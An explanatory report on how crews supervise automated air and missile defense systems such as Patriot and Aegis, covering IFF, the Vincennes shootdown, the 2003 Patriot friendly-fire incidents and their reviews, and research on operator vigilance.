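# Human factors lessons from supervisory control of automated air and missile defense

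## What does the crew do when a computer can fire?

Air and missile defense means finding aircraft and missiles in flight and shooting down the hostile ones before they arrive. Much of the research on how people do this job concerns two American systems. The Army's Patriot, which protects places on land, consists of a mobile radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The Navy's Aegis does similar work from cruisers and destroyers. In both, a computer can handle an engagement from the first radar echo to missile launch while a crew watches at consoles. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have been asking for decades what that crew can realistically contribute.

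Just after the Second World War, sailors coordinated a warship's sensors and weapons by hand, according to Young (1992) in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*. Radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons ended this practice because the constant corrections between radar and missile needed a computer. The Navy first deployed Aegis in 1983. Automated air defense is now common, and Watts and Bode (2021) list 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*. They also warn that manufacturers and armed forces keep many capabilities secret, that public descriptions of automation are vague and sometimes contradictory, and that outsiders rarely know the rules of engagement, which define when a crew may shoot.

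### In the loop and on the loop

The terms for human control of automated weapons come largely from engineering psychology. Hawley (2017) worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, much of that time as an Army psychologist. Drawing on that experience, his *Patriot Wars* places control on a continuum from manual operation to full autonomy. People are "in the loop" when they keep certain key functions and make most of the decisions. For a weapon, this means the system cannot complete an engagement without a person's decision. Under supervisory control, also called "on the loop", the computer runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed.

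A crew in the loop and a crew on the loop differ in what happens when they do nothing. If the crew is distracted or confused, a system with the crew in the loop doesn't fire, and the danger is that a real attacker gets through, while a system with the crew on the loop fires anyway.

"On the loop" also covers very different amounts of control. Watts and Bode place the operator of the French Crotale system on the loop, but with only a time-restricted veto, and they put the system's response time at six seconds. A supervised weapon can still count as autonomous. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive, which Montgomery (2019) quotes in the Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine*, defined a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. The definition expressly included weapons that an operator can override.

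### One object, from detection to intercept

When something flies into the radar's coverage, the computer does nearly all of the detecting. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), a public fact file, the Aegis radar detects and tracks automatically, and it can follow more than 100 targets while it also searches the sky and guides missiles. The crew can tell it which sectors to concentrate on, but they also have to know when to doubt it. Montgomery explains that a turbulent atmosphere or a cluttered coastline can produce false contacts and hide real ones. Birds are also a problem, and Defense Media Network mentions software filters that keep slow-flying seabirds from overloading the computer that holds the tactical picture.

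The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, the running record of one detected object, with its position, speed and assigned identity. On an Aegis ship, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, it merges reports from several sensors into a single track file. People check the result. FAS's *Division Officer Training*, a copy of a Navy course text, makes one supervisor responsible for the accuracy of contact information and in charge of both the sailors who track air and surface contacts and the operator who identifies them. From this point on, the crew work from the track and may never see the object itself. If the track is wrong, they have to find that out from other information.

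The next two questions are easy to confuse. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as an airplane or a ballistic missile, while identification determines whose it is. Software is good at classification when the object behaves typically, because it can compare speed, altitude and course with stored values. Identification depends much more on information that radar doesn't measure, such as a flight schedule, an intelligence report or a radio call from a pilot in trouble. Hawley's diagram of the Patriot decision cycle divides the work in about the same way, with the radar detecting and classifying objects and people adding outside information and context.

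The crew must also decide which tracks are dangerous and how urgent the danger is. A computer can rank threats by measurable quantities, including how close a track will pass if it holds its course. Humans judge whether the pilot means to attack and whether the rules of engagement permit a shot. Meanwhile, the computer works out where to send a missile so that it meets the target (the fire-control solution) and matches the target with a weapon. In NAVSEA's outline, operators select the weapon. Montgomery writes that Aegis can select one without human intervention. The crew choose how much of the sequence to automate, so both accounts can be true of the same ship at different times.

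Then someone authorizes the shot, or the system fires because nobody stops it. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, but only by realizing in the seconds left that the track was mislabeled. The PAC-3, the newest Patriot interceptor in Hawley's account, uses its own seeker as it approaches the target and destroys it by direct collision, so it may still hit a target that was misidentified.

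### What IFF can settle

The crew's best-known aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe), which works separately from the radar echo. An interrogator near the radar transmits a coded radio query, a transponder aboard the aircraft automatically replies with its own code, and the equipment on the ground or ship attaches the reply to a track.

Queries and answers come in numbered modes. Mode II is military. In Montgomery's example, a Mode II reply, together with a track's speed, altitude, bearing and range, might mark it as a US military aircraft. Air traffic controllers use Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft answer, so the crew cannot tell an airliner from a fighter by a Mode III reply alone. Other modes are encrypted, and only an aircraft carrying the right cryptographic key can answer them correctly.

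Identification friend or foe (IFF) can only identify friends. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence either way. An enemy will not answer, and neither will a friend whose transponder has failed, is switched off or holds the wrong code. How the crew treat an aircraft that does not answer therefore depends on what they assume about aircraft they cannot identify.

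The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how much that assumption matters. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, which its crew had mistaken for an Iranian F-14 fighter. A crewman had wrongly reported a military identification signal from the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that this error had not been critical. Without it, he said in remarks reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the plane would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile". Crowe was defending the ship, so his view of the crew's culpability deserves some caution, but his remark still indicates that the default was to treat the airliner as hostile until it was shown to be harmless.

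The crew did look for proof elsewhere. The anti-air warfare coordinator, the officer handling air threats, had a sailor check the published flight schedule, and the sailor reported finding no such flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake partly to the dark room, a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's delay.

### Three kinds of target

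IFF matters most for aircraft. An aircraft may be friendly, hostile or civilian, and the people aboard can answer a radio call or turn around. If there is time, the crew may get better evidence by waiting.

A crew has much less reason to wait before firing at a tactical ballistic missile. Such a missile, like the Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991, burns its rocket briefly and then falls toward its target along an arc. It has nobody aboard, carries no transponder, and arrives fast. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic firing, accepts that the details of such an engagement are too complex and too rushed for a person in the loop.

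An anti-radiation missile homes on radar emissions, so one flying at a Patriot battery is heading for the crew's own radar. Crews may therefore engage it in self-defense, under looser rules than those for an ordinary aircraft. An aircraft descending toward the battery can produce a track much like that of an anti-radiation missile.

If the computer misclassifies an airplane as a missile, the airplane therefore loses the benefit of the doubt it would otherwise get, and it may also lose the minutes in which somebody could have noticed the mistake.

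### The Patriot crew and its two modes

The crew of a Patriot battery controls it from the engagement control station, a cramped shelter on the back of a truck. A tactical control officer and an enlisted assistant work at the two consoles that show the air picture, and a third soldier handles communications. An officer at battalion headquarters, called the tactical director, coordinates several of these stations. The battalion operates under an Air Force controlling authority. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after Patriot batteries had shot down a second friendly aircraft, the Air Force took away the units' authority to fire even in self-defense. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. As a result, the people with the most detailed view of a track often lack the authority to decide to shoot at it.

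The station has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement but fires only if an operator authorizes it, so the crew are "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew are "on the loop". Hawley regards semi-automatic Patriot as a modest step beyond Hawk, the missile system that preceded it, and automatic mode as a much larger one.

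Hawley once asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the logic for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to meet a Soviet nuclear strike at the edge of space. Safeguard needed a human go-ahead to begin, and after that the computer ran the battle. This made sense because little that was friendly or civilian would be up there, and a mistaken launch would have been a tolerable risk in the middle of a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower, busier air, where Hawley calls the same logic "brittle" because it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous cases.

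Hawley's early studies for the Army supported the view that automatic mode did not suit conventional air threats, and when Patriot entered service in January 1984, the official guidance told units not to use it. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds. By Hawley's account, the Army came home far too confident in automatic mode. He had argued for caution and lost, which may bias his account, but he does not oppose all automation. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot.

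Hawley complains that there is little middle ground between the two modes. Automatic mode offers few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence the engagement logic as it runs. Crews can limit automatic firing to one class of target, since he describes batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". This helps only if the computer classifies targets correctly. If it mislabels a track as a ballistic missile, the system will fire on that track by default.

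### Aegis and the captain's rules

The Army and the Navy once considered building a single system, but a joint investigation in the late 1960s concluded that a completely common design was not practical. According to Montgomery, the two services then developed quite different training and habits for technically very similar machines.

Aegis crews assemble sensor data and control weapons in the warship's combat information center. These centers predate the computers, and a US Fleet definition from March 1945, reproduced by the Naval History and Heritage Command, made their staff responsible for keeping the commanding officer informed of the location, identity and movement of friendly and enemy craft. Young's list of Aegis stations includes a radar system controller, a tactical information coordinator, a missile system supervisor and a tactical action officer, to whom the captain may delegate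 some responsibilities. Among the operators Montgomery interviewed, however, the accepted view was that a human should always decide whether to use lethal force, and that this person should be the commanding officer.

A captain cannot consider a hundred tracks one by one, so Aegis lets the crew make decisions in advance. They write "doctrine statements", if-then rules that a computer applies to every track. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes them as defining automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. Montgomery's list of possible conditions includes range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, whether the track is inbound, how close it will come, its identity, its IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. Here is a made-up example, much simpler than a real one: if an unidentified air track is inbound, below a set altitude,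 above a set speed and not responding to IFF, assign a missile to it.

Before a deployment, the crew obtain the characteristics of likely threats in the area and write rules to fit them. They should revise the rules when the ship moves to another area. A captain who activates a rule that permits firing is deciding about a class of tracks without having seen any of them. This is still a human decision, but the captain can make it days before it takes effect.

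The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' combat-system manuals, refers in general terms to manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. On a particular Aegis ship, the meaning of these terms depends on which doctrine statements the crew have activated and on the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed, analog switch that enables or disables the missile launchers. Aegis can detect, identify, choose a weapon and fire while people only watch, or stay "on the loop", but Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately requires a human step before the engagement, through both its rules and this switch. The crew therefore remain in the loop in normal use.

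The operators Montgomery interviewed did not trust Aegis enough to want it to fire without human approval, partly because the radar makes mistakes and partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this distrust is justified. Montgomery thinks that relying on a human backstop is becoming dangerous as supersonic anti-ship missiles spread. But an incomplete understanding of the rules is a problem even when a person approves each shot, because that person relies on how the rules have already handled the track.

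### Who has studied these crews

Research on these jobs is older than either system. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a think tank working for the Air Force, put whole crews into simulated air defense centers and watched how they learned to handle heavier traffic. University psychologists studied attention, decision making and trust in the laboratory, often using students in place of operators. The Army Research Institute studied how soldiers were selected and trained, and the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, examined Patriot's human problems after 2003 at an Army general's request. The Vincennes was the turning point for the Navy. The Los Angeles Times, in its 1988 editorial *Tragedy Without Blame*, expected the Navy to study stress among crews handling highly sophisticated equipment, and the Navy did. The program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), drew on Navy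 laboratories in San Diego, which concentrated on decision aids and displays, and in Orlando, which concentrated on training.

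## What went wrong when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

The coalition that invaded Iraq in March 2003 deployed as many as 62 Patriot fire units, or batteries, 40 of them American. Their mission was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a third friendly aircraft had attacked a battery.

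### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, Kuwait time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. Most accounts give the date as 22 March, since it was not yet midnight in London. The second aircraft had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their display, heading straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired, and the interceptor killed both men in the second Tornado.

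This sequence comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of an RAF board of inquiry. If this account is right, people decided to fire, and a rule requiring human approval would not by itself have saved the aircraft.

The computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad. The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending aircraft that didn't answer IFF could satisfy them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq actually had. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, wasn't satisfied with this explanation. He told The Register (*Patriot missile*, 2004) that the only such missile in the region was the American HARM. HARM flies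 at roughly 2,000 feet per second, while the Tornado could not have been flying much faster than 800. Very broad criteria might explain why the computer confused the two despite this difference, but the ministry didn't say whether the criteria included speed.

A working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The board suspected a power supply failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew had no reason to think they needed them.

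Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery may have lacked the codes because it had limited communications. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. It had no data link, so the crew couldn't see what other units were tracking. The board thought that information would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

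Postol also questioned whether the transponder had failed at all. He inferred from the ministry's summary that the battery's data recorder had been off, which would leave only the crew's account as evidence that they had queried the aircraft properly. The summary lists the Tornado's own recorder, the wreckage and witness statements as evidence, but no recording from the battery. However, investigators concluded that the battery's Mode 4 interrogator had worked throughout the engagement. They also found no sign that the Tornado had responded to anyone else's queries, so a fault aboard the aircraft is still the better explanation.

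If the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. It isn't clear how long they could have waited. The ministry says they had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. Perhaps the two accounts start timing at different events, though neither source states this. The crew could have questioned the label if they had a minute, but could have done little more than read it in ten seconds.

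### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radar missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a ground radar had locked on but may have taken it for an Iraqi one.

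The crew may not have been at their consoles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that they had taken cover and left the system on automatic. If so, no one was supervising it for a while. The article doesn't name a source for this detail or explain why the battery had not already fired.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter traveling with the battery, remembered a flash of white light that everybody took for Iraqi mortar fire. He said that some of the incoming ballistic missiles on the operators' screens did not exist and that others were American aircraft. According to The Register, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into one command post shouting at the operators not to shoot. Riggs wasn't a specialist, but a false missile track of the kind he described led to a death nine days after the F-16 incident.

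Pilots had noticed the danger too. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some dropped chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), maneuvered hard and radioed the airborne controllers to get the battery to release its lock, according to the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*. UPI (2003) reported that Navy Lieutenant Nathan White listed Patriots among his main worries in his last e-mail home.

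### How "ready" came to mean "fire"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby, which in effect added a makeshift human approval step. The computer could still track a target and prepare an engagement, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

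On 2 April, White was flying an F/A-18C near Karbala. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile to their battalion's command center, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." There was no missile, and in Hawley's account, investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

The director ordered the launchers out of standby to prepare them to fire. In semi-automatic mode, an operator would still have had to authorize the shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and their computers were already tracking an object labeled as one. Only standby was keeping the batteries from firing, so the first launcher to become ready fired automatically. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

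Two PAC-3 interceptors hit White's aircraft, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In Hawley's reconstruction, their seekers searched for a ballistic missile, found nothing, and picked up the jet instead. He doubts the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The official version leaves out the misunderstanding. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. In that summary, the command center had to launch quickly and ordered the battery to "launch status", as if the director had meant to fire. Hawley's more specific account deserves more weight because he had read the investigation documents and interviewed people who knew the cases, but little public evidence is available to check it against.

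His own accounts also differ. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, as did the Defense Science Board. In 2017 he wrote that the track was false and that the jet was in the wrong place. Better classification software might help when a real aircraft is mislabeled, but it may do nothing about a track with no object behind it, for which the crew would need some way to check that anything was there.

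Two batteries reported the missile, which must have looked like confirmation. Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together were picking up one another's radar signals and generating false targets. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, added that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries side by side. Postol's explanation is conjecture, though it fits the interference that Hawley mentions. If it is right, the two reports could have had the same cause, and the second would then have added much less evidence than it seemed to.

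### What the reviews concluded

The British review listed eight factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss but did not rank them. Five concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's transponder, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. Britain could not rewrite Patriot's software, so most of the published recommendations concern things it could change or press for, such as a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test query to each aircraft after takeoff.

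The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defense over the whole campaign a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened their areas, certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth. The Board identified three shortfalls related to the friendly-fire incidents.

One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. An Army lessons-learned briefing, which Government Executive obtained, gave a partial explanation. In earlier tests, queries from too many radars had overloaded the transponders. A battery might therefore get no answer from a friendly aircraft even if the aircraft's transponder was working.

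Another problem was a lack of shared situation awareness. Military planners tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radar aircraft pooled their data and agreed on which track was which. The Board found that the communication links and the means of matching tracks were "simply not there", and that a battery could be operating very much on its own.

The remaining shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy and the displays and software built around it. The system ran largely on automatic and the Army trained operators to trust it, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, crews fought nine missile engagements in thirty days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to occur. The Board recommended giving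 operators more control over the battery's major actions.

Raytheon's spokesman stressed to MIT Technology Review that the problems with IFF and situation awareness extended beyond Patriot. That is true, and the Board said so too, but it leaves out the shortfall in Patriot's own design and operation.

The findings of the Army's board of inquiry are harder to assess because its reports are classified, but Hawley quotes a few phrases from them. The board criticized "rote drills" in training and "blind faith in technology", and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

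Hawley then conducted his own assessment for the Army Research Laboratory in the summer and fall of 2004. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, had asked about the operators' vigilance and their trust in automation. He was more interested in how the branch had reached a point where such incidents were nearly inevitable than in another minute-by-minute reconstruction. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

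Hawley calls the underlying problem undisciplined automation. Engineers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out exactly what those tasks were or whether people could do them. A series of operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would catch these mistakes, but it never tested whether they could, and it didn't use the test results in training. Meanwhile, the apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system, and Army personnel practices put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Through these small steps, the Army came to operate a barely supervised weapon among many friendly aircraft without anyone having to decide to do so.

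The Board and the laboratory reached similar conclusions largely independently. The Board's task force finished in June 2004, before Hawley's team had done most of its work, and the task force's published list of briefings includes none from the laboratory. Their agreement therefore gives the conclusions some support, although both relied on the military's own investigations.

The Board wanted operators to have more control, but the Army inquiry thought those same operators did not know enough. Giving a poorly trained crew another manual control would satisfy the Board's recommendation only on paper. Hawley argued that soldiers must make the decisions themselves, rather than accept the computer's recommendation uncritically.

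### Two out of eleven

Hawley's reports give Patriot's fratricide rate in the campaign as 18%. Two of the 11 engagements by US units were against friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

The 18% figure measures how often Patriot was wrong when it fired, not how dangerous it was to a given flight. By the Board's count of sorties, Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,000. A critic could accurately cite the first figure and a defender the second.

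The total also combines two different track records. Patriot fired ten times at what it had labeled a ballistic missile, and nine of those targets were ballistic missiles. It fired once at what it had labeled an anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado. The total excludes the F-16 incident, because the battery never fired, and any bad engagements that a crew or technician stopped in time.

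Eleven engagements are too few to predict a future friendly-fire rate. Without the F/A-18 shootdown, the rate would have been 10%. But Hawley reasonably calls the actual rate unacceptable, since Patriot's users had believed that the system would never confuse aircraft with missiles.

### Blaming the director, or the people above

Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado shootdown and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British agreed that the crew had followed the rules.

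In the F/A-18 case, however, an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director, reasoning that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by what people learned later. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged.

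The board's charge also fits poorly with Hawley's reconstruction. If he is right, the decisive mistake was the order to bring the launchers to ready. A director who thought this was only a preparation would have had to realize that missiles were in the air and then doubt a track that two batteries had reported, all within seconds. The evidence the board relied on is not public, so the board may have had a stronger case than Hawley allows. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he told the Washington Post (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

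McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, tried to avoid assigning blame. He used a method developed by his supervisor, Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of component failures. Each level of an organization is supposed to set limits on the level below and get feedback on whether those limits hold. Accidents tend to happen when someone's understanding of the situation no longer matches reality, so the analyst asks what people at each level believed and why their actions made sense to them.

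McCarthy examined seven levels in the Tornado case, from the battery and the aircrew up to the combined headquarters in Qatar. The battery crew believed that Mode 4 would identify any friendly aircraft. Once the symbol appeared, the crew probably had too little time to call battalion headquarters over the radio relay. But headquarters had let the battery operate without a data link. It could have used the relay beforehand to send narrower missile criteria for the crew to enter by hand. The air command had set speeds and heights for the approach to Ali Al Salem without considering where the Patriots were.

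McCarthy worked from the British and Defense Science Board summaries, so he had no new facts about the accident. His method also defines accidents as failures of control, so an analyst using it will tend to find one at every level. Still, his analysis shows that several people higher up had hours or days in which they could have prevented the accident, while the crew had a minute at most. Arguments about the crew's decision can overlook this difference. He didn't analyze the F/A-18 shootdown, the case in which the Army proposed to reprimand someone.

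### The classified record and the 1992 warning

Much of the evidence is still not public. The Board classified its full report and released only a short summary. The RAF inquiry is public only as a summary for nonspecialists. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and the online version did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. The exact classification criteria, the radar data and most of what the Army inquiry wrote about its own crews are also missing from the public record.

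Hawley led one of the investigations, read the classified reports of another, and is now the main public source on both. He had opposed relying on automatic mode long before the war, though none of this makes him wrong. He also criticizes his own profession. When he reviewed about 20 years of human factors assessments of Patriot, he found that they never discussed the two central problems, effective supervision and inadequate training.

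His warning dates from 1992, when he was working on automation in air defense command and control at Fort Bliss. He had concluded from research on people and automation that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. When conversations with the system's developers changed nothing, he wrote a paper called *The Human Side of Automation*, which applied that research to air defense, but the Army continued as before.

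In 2004 Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. That is strong praise, but the account is Hawley's own. The 1992 version was unpublished, and the laboratory released the paper only in 2005, with two coauthors, so readers can't be sure what he had written before the accidents. Hawley claims less for his field, writing that researchers can predict the kinds of error a badly supervised system will produce, but not how many or when. They could not have foreseen the order to bring the launchers to ready, but their warning could have led commanders to ask what such an order would do in automatic mode.

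### What the Army changed

The Air Force had already taken away the batteries' authority to fire on their own. In Hawley's opinion, the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army revised its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and added oversight to the chain of command.

The main addition to that chain was a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, which Hawley compares to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. Its staff would see more of the air picture than a crew in a battery's control station, and they would take over the decision to fire. The Army was conceding, in a phrase Hawley quotes, that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements. But ballistic missiles allow very little time, so the center had to improve decisions without slowing them too much.

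The Army tested the new center together with a software upgrade meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. A unit trained for the test until the summer of 2006. Hawley's team, which evaluated human performance, found that the crews completed their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test could not clearly show whether the new arrangement was at fault. According to Hawley, the human performance problems were nevertheless mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

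In 2017 he reported that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested Patriot upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators met a situation they had not trained for.

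## Can operators stay alert when almost nothing happens?

Sixty years before Major General Vane asked about the vigilance of Patriot crews, the Royal Air Force was worried about its own radar operators. They flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their radar scopes for the small blip of a German submarine. They were well trained and motivated, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the alertness of tank crews, they missed more blips as a watch went on. In 1943, according to the 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth got the job of finding out why.

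### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a deliberately dull substitute for the radar, which he called the Clock Test. People watched a six-inch pointer move in a circle over a plain white surface. It advanced the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, and they had to report each skip. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev's short retrospective on Mackworth's 1948 paper, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At those rates, only about one movement in 100 to 150 was a skip.

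Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Many later experiments have reproduced this vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. A 1974 analysis by Teichner found that the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Shalev concludes that maintaining performance over long periods is beyond human capacity. That seems too strong, since performance fell but people still caught most of the skips. The fall would still be serious on a flight searching for submarines, because a missed blip could be the only one of the flight.

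Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. People who watched for half an hour and then rested for half an hour recovered fully. In another version, people also had to listen for a telephone message. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but after an hour, when a caller urged them to try harder, they improved sharply. Mackworth told others to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft shown on a second board would supposedly enter a danger zone, but this made no difference.

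The telephone call both interrupted and encouraged people, so we can't tell which helped. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) credit the interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The danger-zone result supports their explanation, because the danger zone gave people a reason to be alert without interrupting the watch.

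### What makes the decline worse

Operators miss more signals when the signals are faint, brief or rare, and when they can't predict when or where the next one will appear. Heat can also make them miss more. Mackworth's subjects did best at about 26 degrees Celsius, and later researchers found that long exposure to temperatures above 32 degrees impaired detection.

The events between signals matter just as much. In most vigilance tasks, the operator has to inspect a stream of harmless events, such as the ordinary ticks of Mackworth's pointer, in case one is a signal. People miss more signals when these events come faster (a higher event rate), even when researchers add signals so that they make up the same share of events.

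Having to rely on memory can also make signals harder to detect. Suppose an operator watches two flashing lights. If the signal is that one light is dimmer than the other, the operator can compare them on the display. If the signal is that both lights are dimmer than usual, the operator has to remember their usual brightness. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman concluded that people lose some of their ability to tell signals from harmless events only when they must rely on memory in this way and the events come quickly.

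A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate summarize, had more mixed results. It pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found such losses in most of them. When people had to compare simple sights and sounds with a remembered standard, the average loss was 0.38 at slow event rates and 0.72 at fast ones. These figures are the drop from the first to the last period of the watch, divided by a measure of statistical noise. When people didn't have to remember a standard, the loss was slightly larger at slow rates, at 0.91 against 0.74, but the 0.91 comes from only seven conditions, so that figure may be unreliable.

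By these standards, checking the computer's labels is difficult for a Patriot operator. To notice that a supposed missile is flying too slowly, the operator has to remember how fast missiles fly, and operators in Iraq had a great many tracks to check.

### Boredom or exhaustion

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decrement. Some think the task gives people too little to do, so they become drowsy or start thinking about something else. Others think watching is hard work that drains a limited supply of mental resources.

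Some surprising evidence supports the exhaustion theories. Stress hormones rise during a vigilance task, as they do during a hectic one. When Joel Warm and other researchers asked people to rate their mental workload during vigilance tasks, the ratings were near the top of the scale, generally above those for mental arithmetic. In one experiment, reported fatigue rose by 120 percent in 40 minutes. Exhaustion also explains the effect of event rate better than drowsiness does, because people do worse when events come faster, even though faster events should be more stimulating.

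All this shows that watching is tiring, but it doesn't quite show that tiredness causes the misses. Warm and his colleagues themselves found that brief whiffs of peppermint improved detection without making the task feel any less demanding or stressful.

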